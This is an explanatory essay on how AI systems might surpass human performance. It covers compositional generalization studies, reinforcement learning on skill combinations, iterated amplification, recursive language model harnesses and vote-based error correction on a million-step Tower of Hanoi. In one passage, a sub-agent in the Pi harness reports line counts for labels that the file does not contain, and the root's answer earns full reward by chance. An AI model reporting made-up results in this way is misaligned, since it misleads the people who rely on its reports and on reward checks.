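At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so no method of choosing among the models' answers could score higher. The vote scored far lower. Cunningham makes a similar distinction among kinds of superhuman performance. A system can beat the best person overall by averaging out noise and combining specialists. The strictest kind requires beating whoever does best on each question. Denoising and selection can't do that, because they only pick answers that someone already gives. To do it, he thinks, a system would need to interpolate between what different people know, start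 from better assumptions than people do, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

A model can get past this limit when people have written down things they did not understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws behind them. An AI trained to predict Brahe's entries would do better if it worked out those laws. Cunningham adds that the wording of a request would matter. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model might answer as an astronomer of the time would have, but a prompt written like the start of an observation record could elicit the better prediction. So far this is mostly a possibility in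 principle, and the supplement itself cites studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Whether an imitator would keep learning

People also improve with practice. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, most current AI systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving throughout their existence. In an online debate about a plan that relied on imitation being safe, a critic objected that imitation captures a person at one moment but misses how they figure things out over weeks and months. The plan's author replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too.

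The critic answered that one could say the same of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. It looks ahead with thousands of calls to its network for each move, adjusts the network according to the results, and repeats this over millions of games. Copying a finished AlphaZero is easy, but copying the way it improves is harder. The critic proposed training AlphaZero to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, stopping there, and giving another network the full record of its progress from zero. The second network's weights would be frozen, and the test would be whether it could continue the progress to 3500, far above any human. The critic was sure that it could not, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal state.

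Another participant replied that a language model could do AlphaZero's kind of search in writing. It could list board positions with estimated values, look a few moves ahead, correct the estimates and train on the corrections. The critic did not dispute that this might work, but objected that training on the corrections would change the weights by a method other than imitating people, which the plan's safety argument did not cover. The plan's author first agreed that present methods would fail the chess test, then argued that future imitators could pass it if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero. Such an imitator would learn to run a learning procedure, including the weight changes. The author conceded that developers would first need a good method of continual learning.

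Experiments have not settled the question. In a related debate, one participant cited a study in which a network trained to imitate a reinforcement learner's training history seemed to outperform the learner. A critic pointed out that the network had probably seen later and better play than the graph showed, and the participant agreed that they had misread the study.

The critic's objection still allows for compositional novelty, which means combining familiar things in new ways. In the critic's view, this requires learning nothing new, and it is how language models complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours. The models have seen as much code as someone could read in a century of reading day and night. The objection applies to results that depend on new concepts that build on one another, as when a student must understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors.

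## How well neural networks combine skills they already have

The critic in that debate granted that models can combine what they know, but researchers have disagreed for almost forty years about whether neural networks can do this. They call the ability compositional generalization, which means solving a problem by combining learned skills in a way that training didn't cover. Someone who has learned to poach eggs and to make a cheese sauce can serve the two together without another lesson. Whether a neural network can do the equivalent depends on the kind of combination and, to a surprising degree, on whether its training included any practice at combining skills.

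### An old dispute

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", because both thoughts use the same parts and rule for joining them. A neural network that only learns associations might learn to understand one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could explain thought only by implementing a system of symbols and rules.

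Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument with SCAN, a data set that pairs commands with actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. After training on a random sample of commands, recurrent networks, the usual kind for language at the time, got almost every new command right. Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". The networks got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

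In 2023, the same two researchers published a way around the problem. They trained a network on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules, so it could do well only by getting better at working out new words and recombining them. It matched people on such puzzles, at about 80% correct, and solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly. It still failed on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than it had practiced. Practice can therefore produce a good deal of systematicity in a neural network, although, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, nothing built into the network guarantees it.

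The type of network matters too. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, to apply five functions in a row. With five options at each position, there were 3,125 possible chains. After training on only 30 to 100 of them, written out step by step, the transformer handled the rest almost perfectly. A recurrent network failed the same test, and so did a transformer trained only on each function separately.

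Also in 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues published *Faith and Fate*, which broke tasks such as long multiplication into graphs of small steps. Accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of worked solutions from their training data instead of carrying out the procedure. Later results only partly support this explanation. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs with far more steps than a multiplication, but small models still lose accuracy as tasks require more steps that depend on earlier ones.

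### How image generators make new pictures

Researchers understand one kind of recombination well enough to predict its results. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

An ideal network for this task could never make anything new, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Suppose that the training pictures are φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and that x is the noisy picture at some stage. The noisy picture must have started as one of the training pictures, so the ideal correction pulls x toward each of them in proportion to the probability that it was the source:

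pull on x ∝ Σᵢ (a·φᵢ − x) · P(φᵢ was the source, given x)

Here a is the factor by which the added noise has faded the pictures at that stage. If x drifts slightly toward one training picture, the probability of that picture rises, which pulls x closer still. By the end, x is an exact copy of that picture. So anything original in the output must come from the network's failure to learn the ideal correction.

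Kamb and Ganguli traced the useful part of that failure to two properties of convolutional networks, a common design for images. The first is locality, meaning that the correction to each pixel depends only on a small neighborhood around it. As a result, each patch is in effect matched to a training picture independently of distant patches. The second is equivariance, meaning that the network applies the same rule at every position, so a patch can also be matched to a different position in a training picture. Equivariance without locality would produce only shifted copies of training pictures.

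The result is a new picture, a mosaic in which every patch resembles a patch of some training picture. If a picture had 16 regions and each could follow any of 1,000 training pictures, there would be 10^48 possible mosaics. The real number is smaller because neighboring patches overlap and have to agree.

The theory gives a formula that turns noise into pictures without any training. Only the size of the neighborhood at each stage needs calibrating. Kamb and Ganguli started the formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared their pictures one by one. On four standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces), the median r² was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention, a result they report for only one collection. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence one another,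 and Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it shapes the mosaics into coherent objects. Many current image generators use attention, so the theory explains only part of what they do.

It also explains why diffusion models are known for drawing animals with too many legs. They settle the broad layout of a picture first and the details later, when each correction depends on a smaller area of the picture. If that area becomes too small, the corrections that turn a patch into a leg don't take into account how many legs the animal already has, so every patch can look right on an animal with five legs. Text can go wrong in a similar way if each paragraph follows from the one before but the last contradicts the first.

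### How much evidence a combination needs

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out a comparable account for a deliberately simple language task. The task used 50 symbols and two randomly filled tables. The first table maps two input symbols to an intermediate symbol, and the second maps that symbol and a third input to the answer. The training examples included the three inputs and the answer but not the intermediate symbol.

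A model can solve unseen combinations by substitution. If the pairs AB and CD have always given the same answer when followed by the same third symbol, they are probably interchangeable, so a model that knows the answer for ABE can predict the answer for CDE. Chang and colleagues counted the shared contexts that supported each substitution.

They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 examples, roughly a sixth of the possible combinations of the table entries chosen for training, and tested it on new combinations of those same entries. In principle, half as many examples would have been enough, because they already made every test combination reachable through substitutions with at least one supporting context. In practice, one context was too little, and accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts. Poorly supported combinations lagged even after very long training. When a combination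 needed a table entry that had never appeared in training, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the rate expected from guessing among 50 symbols.

Researchers often count a combination as in distribution if each of its parts occurred in training. All the lagging combinations met that standard, yet the model did not handle them reliably. However, the tables were random, so the model had no regularity to exploit other than substitution. Arithmetic and grammar have many more regularities, so this result measures what substitution alone can achieve and probably underestimates what language models can do.

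Writing out the intermediate symbol reduced the number of examples the model needed, much as writing down the intermediate name helped Llama 3.2 with two-step facts. In a harder case, where one input affects the answer by two routes at once, the model still needed to see almost every combination.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that in real training data, too, individual skills are abundant but most combinations of several skills are rare. They trained a model on 4,000 instructions that each needed one skill. Adding 500 instructions that each combined two skills raised its score on WildBench, a benchmark of complicated requests, from about −23 to 24. GPT-4-turbo, a strong OpenAI model of 2024, scores 55. The 500 examples could hardly have covered every pair of skills, so the model had probably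 learned something more general about requests with several parts. But GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the answers, and some of the gain may come from style.

### Recognizing that a problem is a combination

A model may have every skill a problem requires and still fail to notice that it needs more than one. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), using skills that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, an asterisk before two words tells the model to replace each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them tells it to swap their order, so "* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The prompts mixed examples of each operation alone with a few examples of both together.

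Across 12 open models and nine tasks of this kind, examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the single operations usually hurt. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of examples per operation from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5%. The models typically erred by performing only one operation. The more examples of opposites the prompt contained, the more likely a model was to give the opposites without swapping them. The models mostly relied on matching the symbols, as if the question had to be one of the types shown.

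Worked examples with intermediate steps did not reliably help, because the models sometimes matched an example to the wrong step. The models did better when each single-operation example was written as a combined example with the missing step marked. The models tested ranged from the first Llama to versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 from around the start of 2025, so stronger models may no longer make this mistake on tasks this simple.

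Something similar happens in mathematics. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* that models were more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts if the prompt also listed sub-questions. They took this as evidence that the models had the knowledge but failed to combine it without help. That is plausible, but the sub-questions also reveal part of the plan for solving the problem.

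Robots can fail to combine skills they already have. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) showed a robot how to put cubes in four colors on plates of the same color, then asked for the 12 mismatched pairings. After ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colors but only 9 of 60 with mismatched ones. In one trial it picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one. The researchers suspected that the robot was inferring the task from the scene instead of following the instruction. They added training in which the scene stayed the same while the instruction changed, reusing movements the robot had already seen. Success on mismatched pairings rose to 43 of 60, while success on matching colors stayed at 19 of 20.

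### Practicing the parts and practicing the whole

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark that tests whether such training on separate skills teaches a model to combine them. Programs generate its problems from 40 templates, and its three kinds of test are modeled on Boden's three forms of creativity. Exploratory tests use harder versions of a practiced problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an octagon. Compositional tests require two skills that the model practiced separately. Transformative tests look like practiced problems, but the practiced method does not solve them.

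In one compositional test, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Sun and colleagues chose problems that require merging the skills into one method rather than applying them one after the other.

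The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems at a time. It learned the separate skills well. For example, its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On combined problems it usually gained a few points at most, and in the polynomial example it gained nothing. Its largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, on two pairs of skills, but these gains shrank or vanished when they replaced either skill with a related one.

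Exploratory results were better. On logic puzzles, training added 61 points on problems of the practiced difficulty and 53 on harder ones, though in geometry the gain on harder problems was only 8. Transformative results were mostly near zero. In one problem, the model must count the words of n letters that can be made from a, b and c if no letter may appear n times. The practiced method is to list the cases one by one, but it is quicker to take all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which leaves 240 for n = 5. Training on the slow method rarely led the model to a quick one. On a set of matrix problems, the untrained model scored 70%, and training lowered the score by 30 points, apparently by entrenching the practiced method.

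Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a much more encouraging result by having a model practice combining skills. The model had to predict what a function would do to a string of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, then g(f("abc")) is "ccbbaa". The researchers first made sure that the model knew the individual functions, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final string.

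Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions, but it still failed to combine them. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it could handle pairs it had never seen, as well as longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary training to predict the next word on the same data produced none of this. So the model seems to have learned a general way to feed one function's result into the next, which it could apply to whatever functions it knew.

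*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) treats this habit as a separate set of skills. Its experiments use 24 of the same string functions and add ten "routing mechanisms", ways of arranging a function's inputs. A model can learn all 24 functions without learning how to route one into another, and practice on single functions never requires routing.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of practice on data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer, such as lists and search trees. One group of models practiced single operations, such as inserting the number 4 at a given place in a list, and another practiced whole sequences of insertions and deletions. The models trained on structures of 5 to 10 elements and were tested on structures of up to 30.

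Practice on sequences improved performance on both single operations and mixed sequences, while practice on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences. Three small open models from different developers showed the same pattern. The difference was largest in a task that splits a list, processes the two halves separately and merges the results. All the models performed the individual operations almost perfectly. But as the lists grew, the accuracy of models that had practiced only single operations fell to almost zero on the whole task, because merging requires using results from much earlier in the text. Practice on whole tasks helped a great deal, although accuracy still dropped sharply on longer lists.

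He and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the difference. If a model's average error on single steps is ε, its probability of failing somewhere in a chain of T steps is at most C · ε. C depends on how well the practice covered the situations that come up inside a chain, and at best it equals T. Even then, a model that errs on 2% of steps could fail on up to 60% of 30-step chains, or about 45% if its errors are independent. If chains lead to situations that single-step practice rarely includes, C is larger and low error on single steps guarantees even less. Errors don't accumulate this way when going from whole chains to single steps, because a model that completes whole chains must usually get the first step right.

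Practice on whole tasks did not teach models the skills they lacked. He et al. tested models on trees that organize points by two coordinates, after the models had practiced on trees that organize single numbers. The new task required splitting a set of points along one dimension, which the models had not practiced. They improved slightly, but training directly on the new task helped much more. Restating familiar problems as stories about clinic appointments or space travel also produced modest gains.

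Other experiments differ on how much help a model needs to start combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. When the model had first learned from worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning on three to five parts achieved nothing, although the model could do each part. The paper notes a tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine skills from rewards alone. Starting difficulty may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model occasionally gets right, and a model may get a two-part chain right by chance much more often than a four-part one.

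The shape of a combination affects how soon a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, players can reach 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), a balanced shape that combines two independent calculations at the end. They can reach 38 as 2 + (3 × (5 + 7)), a right-leaning shape in which each operation needs the result of the one to its right. Reinforcement learning produced solutions with shapes absent from training, so the model was reusing partial solutions. It mastered balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on right-leaning ones.

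Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them, and programming is the main exception. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model with four billion parameters on six separate kinds of programming task, including rotating objects, moving boxes and gravity. On unseen pairs, such as a moving box with gravity, the share of programs that passed every test rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The paper contrasts this with the weak results in *OMEGA* and suggests that code is easier to combine than symbolic mathematics. Parts of a program can often sit side by side, unlike the steps of a proof. In programming too, the success rate stayed near zero on tasks that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

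### Whether the base model could already do it

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it mainly makes a model produce more often what its base model could already produce. They compared models before and after training on mathematics and programming, and found that the base models' samples already included the reasoning paths of the trained models. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Learning from the outputs of a stronger model did expand what a model could do.

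Much of this debate depends on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and training raises this to 50%. The base model's pass@k is 63% with 100 attempts and more than 99% with 500, so the gap between the two models almost disappears. Critics conclude that the base model already had the ability.

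Yuan and colleagues reply that this conclusion holds only on tasks where the base model already does fairly well. It is likely to fail for combinations of skills. If a base model gets each step right 30% of the time, it will get eight steps in a row right about once in 15,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is only about 6%. The solution lies within the base model's distribution only in the sense that almost any text does.

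The cleanest evidence against the critics comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything the model had learned from. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The trained model solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. A simpler method, in which the model learns only from its own successful attempts, helped early on and then stalled. The task was artificial, while Yue and colleagues used real mathematics and code, where base models have read many worked solutions. Both findings could therefore be correct for the kind of task each study used.

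The two sides disagree more about the combinations than about the individual skills. Yuan and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues describe their results as new combinations of skills the model already had, which is what compositional novelty requires. In the eight-step example, training that made the right chain reliable would raise its probability about 15,000-fold. This is large compared with the gain from best-of-100 sampling but tiny compared with the 10^20-fold increase that repeated selection at every step could produce.

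### What scale changes

Larger models do not automatically combine skills better. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that the second could be solved only with the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three problems. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After training that included pairs |
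|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The largest model did worse than the next largest when neither had practiced on pairs. After practicing on pairs, the smallest model did about as well as a model more than three times its size that had not.

Scale seems to help most when the training data covers enough different combinations. He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Florian Redhardt and colleagues, which found that larger models and more data can produce generalization to unseen combinations under this condition. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, increasing the model's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change how fast the number of examples needed grew with the number of symbols.

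Controlled tests of this kind require knowing what a model was trained on, so most use small open models. Sun and colleagues also tested leading models of early 2025, whose accuracy fell to near zero on the most complex problems. Such failures are a poor guide to the limits of the strongest 2026 systems. The conditions that separate success from failure may apply to those systems more reliably, since they recur across quite different tasks.

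Models are good at chaining familiar steps, where each step feeds the next, once they have practiced chaining, even with other steps. They are also good at combining parts that can sit side by side, as in code. They do much worse when they must merge two skills into a single method or bring separate lines of work back together, and longer chains make both problems worse. Larger models, more data and practice on combinations can all help with these problems, but in the experiments described here, none of them reliably supplied a skill or a way of seeing the problem that was missing from the start.

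## Splitting a large task into steps a model already handles

Small models lose accuracy on long tasks even when they perform each operation almost perfectly. One remedy is for a person or a program to split the task, give each piece to a separate model call that includes nothing else, and join the answers. Each call then contains a problem of a familiar kind and size, even if nobody has attempted the whole task before.

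### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification uses this idea to train AI on tasks that people cannot judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train a model to imitate human judgments, which may be poor, or train it on long-term results, which would each take about ten years to arrive.

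Under iterated amplification, the person making the comparison asks copies of the current model narrower questions, such as how useful each design is, what it would cost and what might go wrong. The person then combines the answers, which requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept. Developers train the model to predict the combined answer directly, so the copies can handle slightly larger questions in the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

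The 2018 experiments tested this on five toy puzzles, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule moved each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to find an item's position after up to 63 applications of the rule. The algorithm split each question roughly in half. To find an item's position after 50 applications, it had the model find the position after 25, then find where an item starting there would be after another 25. Other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating formulas that referred to one another.

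The models learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per puzzle. But each puzzle already had a known way to be split into steps, and Christiano and his co-authors wrote that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks.

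The researchers were also optimistic because the split does not have to be efficient. A team that does even 10% better than a single copy gives the next model something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, without the office politics of a human team. But the researchers conceded that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

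### Keeping the text outside the model

Developers now usually split tasks with a harness, a program that controls the input to each language model call and what happens to the output. In a common design, the harness sends the model a transcript at each turn, containing the task, the model's earlier messages and the output of every tool it has used. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the transcript. After many turns, the prompt is long, tangled and unlike those the model was trained on, and the model may fail at pieces it could solve separately.

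*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a Recursive Language Model, or RLM. This harness stores the long text outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root, is given the question and the length of the text. It writes short programs that print part of the text, search it, or send pieces of it to other model calls. Each sub-call receives only its own instruction and piece of text. The program stores the answers in variables, so the root can count or sort thousands of them without reading them.

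The three researchers call a task locally in distribution if the harness splits it so that each model call receives a familiar, solvable input, even when the whole task is unlike anything in training. In a footnote, they explain that they use "in-distribution" colloquially for prompts that models can reasonably respond to, and that the model need not have trained on each input. If a piece counts as in distribution because models succeed on it, then it is partly true by definition that models do well on such pieces. The term also covers only the inputs to each call, not the model's choices in response.

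One example used a list of 6,374 general-knowledge questions, about 618,000 characters long. Each question's answer was one of six kinds, such as a place, a number or a person. The task was to say whether "human being" answers were more or less common than "entity" answers. The list didn't label the questions by kind of answer, so a keyword search could not count them.

The root began by printing the first 500 characters to see the format. It extracted the question from each line, wrote an instruction for labeling the questions, and tried it on a small sample. It then grouped the questions into 319 batches of up to 20, sent each batch to a sub-call, and counted the labels that came back. It found 1,442 for "human being" and 568 for "entity", but also six for "country", which was not a permitted label. After another small test, the root added those six to "location" and correctly answered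 that "human being" was more common. The run took seven turns and 321 sub-calls.

In training, the root had written much the same program for a list of 787 questions, using 41 sub-calls. The longer task mostly required the root to run the same loop more times, and each sub-call still labeled about 20 questions.

Running a similar program on a longer task does not guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues also tested Pi, a harness for coding agents, on tasks of this kind. During training, Pi's root asked a sub-agent to use a shell command to count the lines with each of two labels, although the file contained no labels. The sub-agent reported counts of 12 and 1. The root's answer happened to be right and earned full reward. On a list eight times longer, the root made the same two requests, got the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong. By the researchers' measure, these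 two runs were much more alike than the RLM's two successful ones.

### Longer texts and other subjects

The main experiments used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on short versions of six tasks, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short versions, but its scores on the long ones did not keep up. With the RLM, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. When ordinary code could solve the task, as in tracing links through a network, harnesses that ran code without calling sub-models also handled the longer versions well. The RLM had the clearest advantage on tasks that required reading and judging each piece.

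The test put the plain model at a disadvantage because some of the texts were longer than it could take in at once, and the researchers had to extend that limit artificially. The test fairly reflects a real limitation, but part of the RLM's advantage came from being able to handle the whole text at all.

Learned splits also carried over to new subjects. In one test, the root trained on ranking 300 tweets by how well they fitted a description, such as implicitly accusing a Gulf monarchy of duplicity. It then ranked 300 chatbot conversations, for example by whether the chatbot had claimed that a role-played identity was real. The same program worked for both, using one sub-call per document to get a relevance score and then sorting the results. In the other tests, the root moved from classifying questions to detecting spam, and from matching pieces of writing by style to matching mathematics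 problems. The RLM transferred best in all three tests.

To check that the pieces were in distribution, the researchers tested whether sub-calls solved them reliably. They did not look for similar prompts in the model's training data. On tasks with an answer key, the sub-calls were usually 80% to 90% accurate, whether the tasks were long or short. For example, the trained system correctly labeled 83.7% of the questions in the long lists. Sub-calls were weaker at matching mathematics problems, scoring 67 on a scale where guessing scores 50.

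An accuracy of 84% would ruin a long chain of reasoning, but it matters much less when comparing counts of 1,442 and 568, because many errors cancel out and the gap is wide. Many of the tasks were counts or rankings of this kind, so the experiments are better evidence that splitting helps with long texts than with long arguments.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. If scores range from 0 to R, the average score on the new tasks is at least

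R − e₁ − R·e₂ − e₃

Here e₁ is how far the system falls short of a perfect score in training, e₂ is how much the root's choice of program changes on the new tasks, and e₃ is how much worse the same programs perform on those tasks. The guarantee is useful when the new tasks need familiar programs and the sub-calls remain reliable. When a task needs a new kind of split, e₂ may be large or the familiar program may fail, and the guarantee is then weak.

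In harder tests, they chose eight benchmarks that did not directly share the structure of the six training tasks, and practice on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, by only 2.4 points. They then used Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, to study separate examples from each benchmark and some of the Qwen model's attempts, and to propose a program for solving each kind of task. Claude also built practice tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Some of these used fake sub-calls with prepared answers, which reduced the computation needed for training. Training Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 worked examples produced RLM-27B.

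| System | Average score on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B without a harness | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in the RLM harness | 46.1 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 48.5 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on the new practice tasks | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B | 58.5 |

Training raised the score from 46.1 to 58.5, which is the headline gain of 26.9%. The harness alone had already added 15.6 points, more than training did. The gains varied by test. The score rose from 51.4 to 82.0 on a test with very long texts but barely moved on a web-research test. On a ranking test, RLM-27B scored 15.2, slightly below the plain model's 15.6. The weaker Qwen3-30B averaged 15.3 in the untrained harness and 22.6 without it, so a harness may not help a model that is poor at choosing splits.

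The researchers also built chains of four tasks, in which solving one task unlocked the next. RLM-27B had solved these tasks 97.5% of the time on their own, so it should have completed about 90% of the chains if its errors were independent. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers had picked tasks on which the model did well. The model completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked in a single growing transcript. After more training, it learned to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, and it completed 77.5%. When the prompt suggested this method but the model hadn't had the extra training, it completed 47.2%.

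### How errors add up

If each step of a chain succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, 100 steps in a row succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Splitting the chain into separate calls does not change this by itself. But it makes each step cheap to repeat, so a program can ask three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three calls are wrong:

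3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With that error rate, 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time, at three times the cost.

Some evidence suggests that errors in long tasks often behave like independent slips. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt included the full procedure. The drop in accuracy on longer lists fitted an accumulation of small random errors, which counts against a collapse in the models' reasoning.

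Shared mistakes limit the gain from voting. Suppose a tenth of the errors are shared, so that on one step in 1,000 every call gives the same wrong answer. Three votes then bring the success rate over 100 steps to about 88%, and no number of votes can raise it above 0.999^100, or about 90%. Over a million steps, about a thousand would go wrong however many votes the program collected.

### A million moves without an error

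In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. According to earlier work they cite, the leading reasoning models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

Each move went to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and all wrong calls agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

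1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Reaching a four-vote lead takes only about four calls per step on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more calls per step.

The model erred on roughly one step in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough, and the system made every move correctly. The model's error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, presumably because each call faced a similar small problem however long the puzzle was.

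Some errors were shared between votes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times, which suggested that errors were independent. But over the full million steps, with a lenient program that repaired badly formatted answers and accepted very long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had anticipated shared errors and discarded long or badly formatted answers, which they thought were a sign of confusion. This removed some of the shared errors. Where that is not enough, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes. Rewording would help if the wording caused the mistake, but probably not if the model had learned something false.

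### Tasks that are hard to split

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because each call needs only the position of the disks, the last move, and a short written strategy that covers every move. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same extreme form of splitting as a baseline, and explains that discarding the history keeps errors from building up in the context. But discarding it also loses anything that might matter later. Someone taking over a half-finished research project needs to know which approaches have failed and why, and whoever writes them a summary can't be sure which details will matter.

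The pieces of a task can also interact. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on its servers, attacks on its routers, and ways the two might interact. The first two parts are clearly smaller than the original task, but the third may be nearly as hard, because an attacker can combine any weakness in the servers with any weakness in the routers.

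Larger pieces make voting expensive as well. If each piece contains m steps, a call casts a correct vote only when it gets all m steps right. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this raises the cost by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single step right. If p is 99%, pieces of 100 steps would cost about 2.7 times as much as single steps, and pieces of 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much. Voting therefore does little for a problem that requires holding a long line of thought together.

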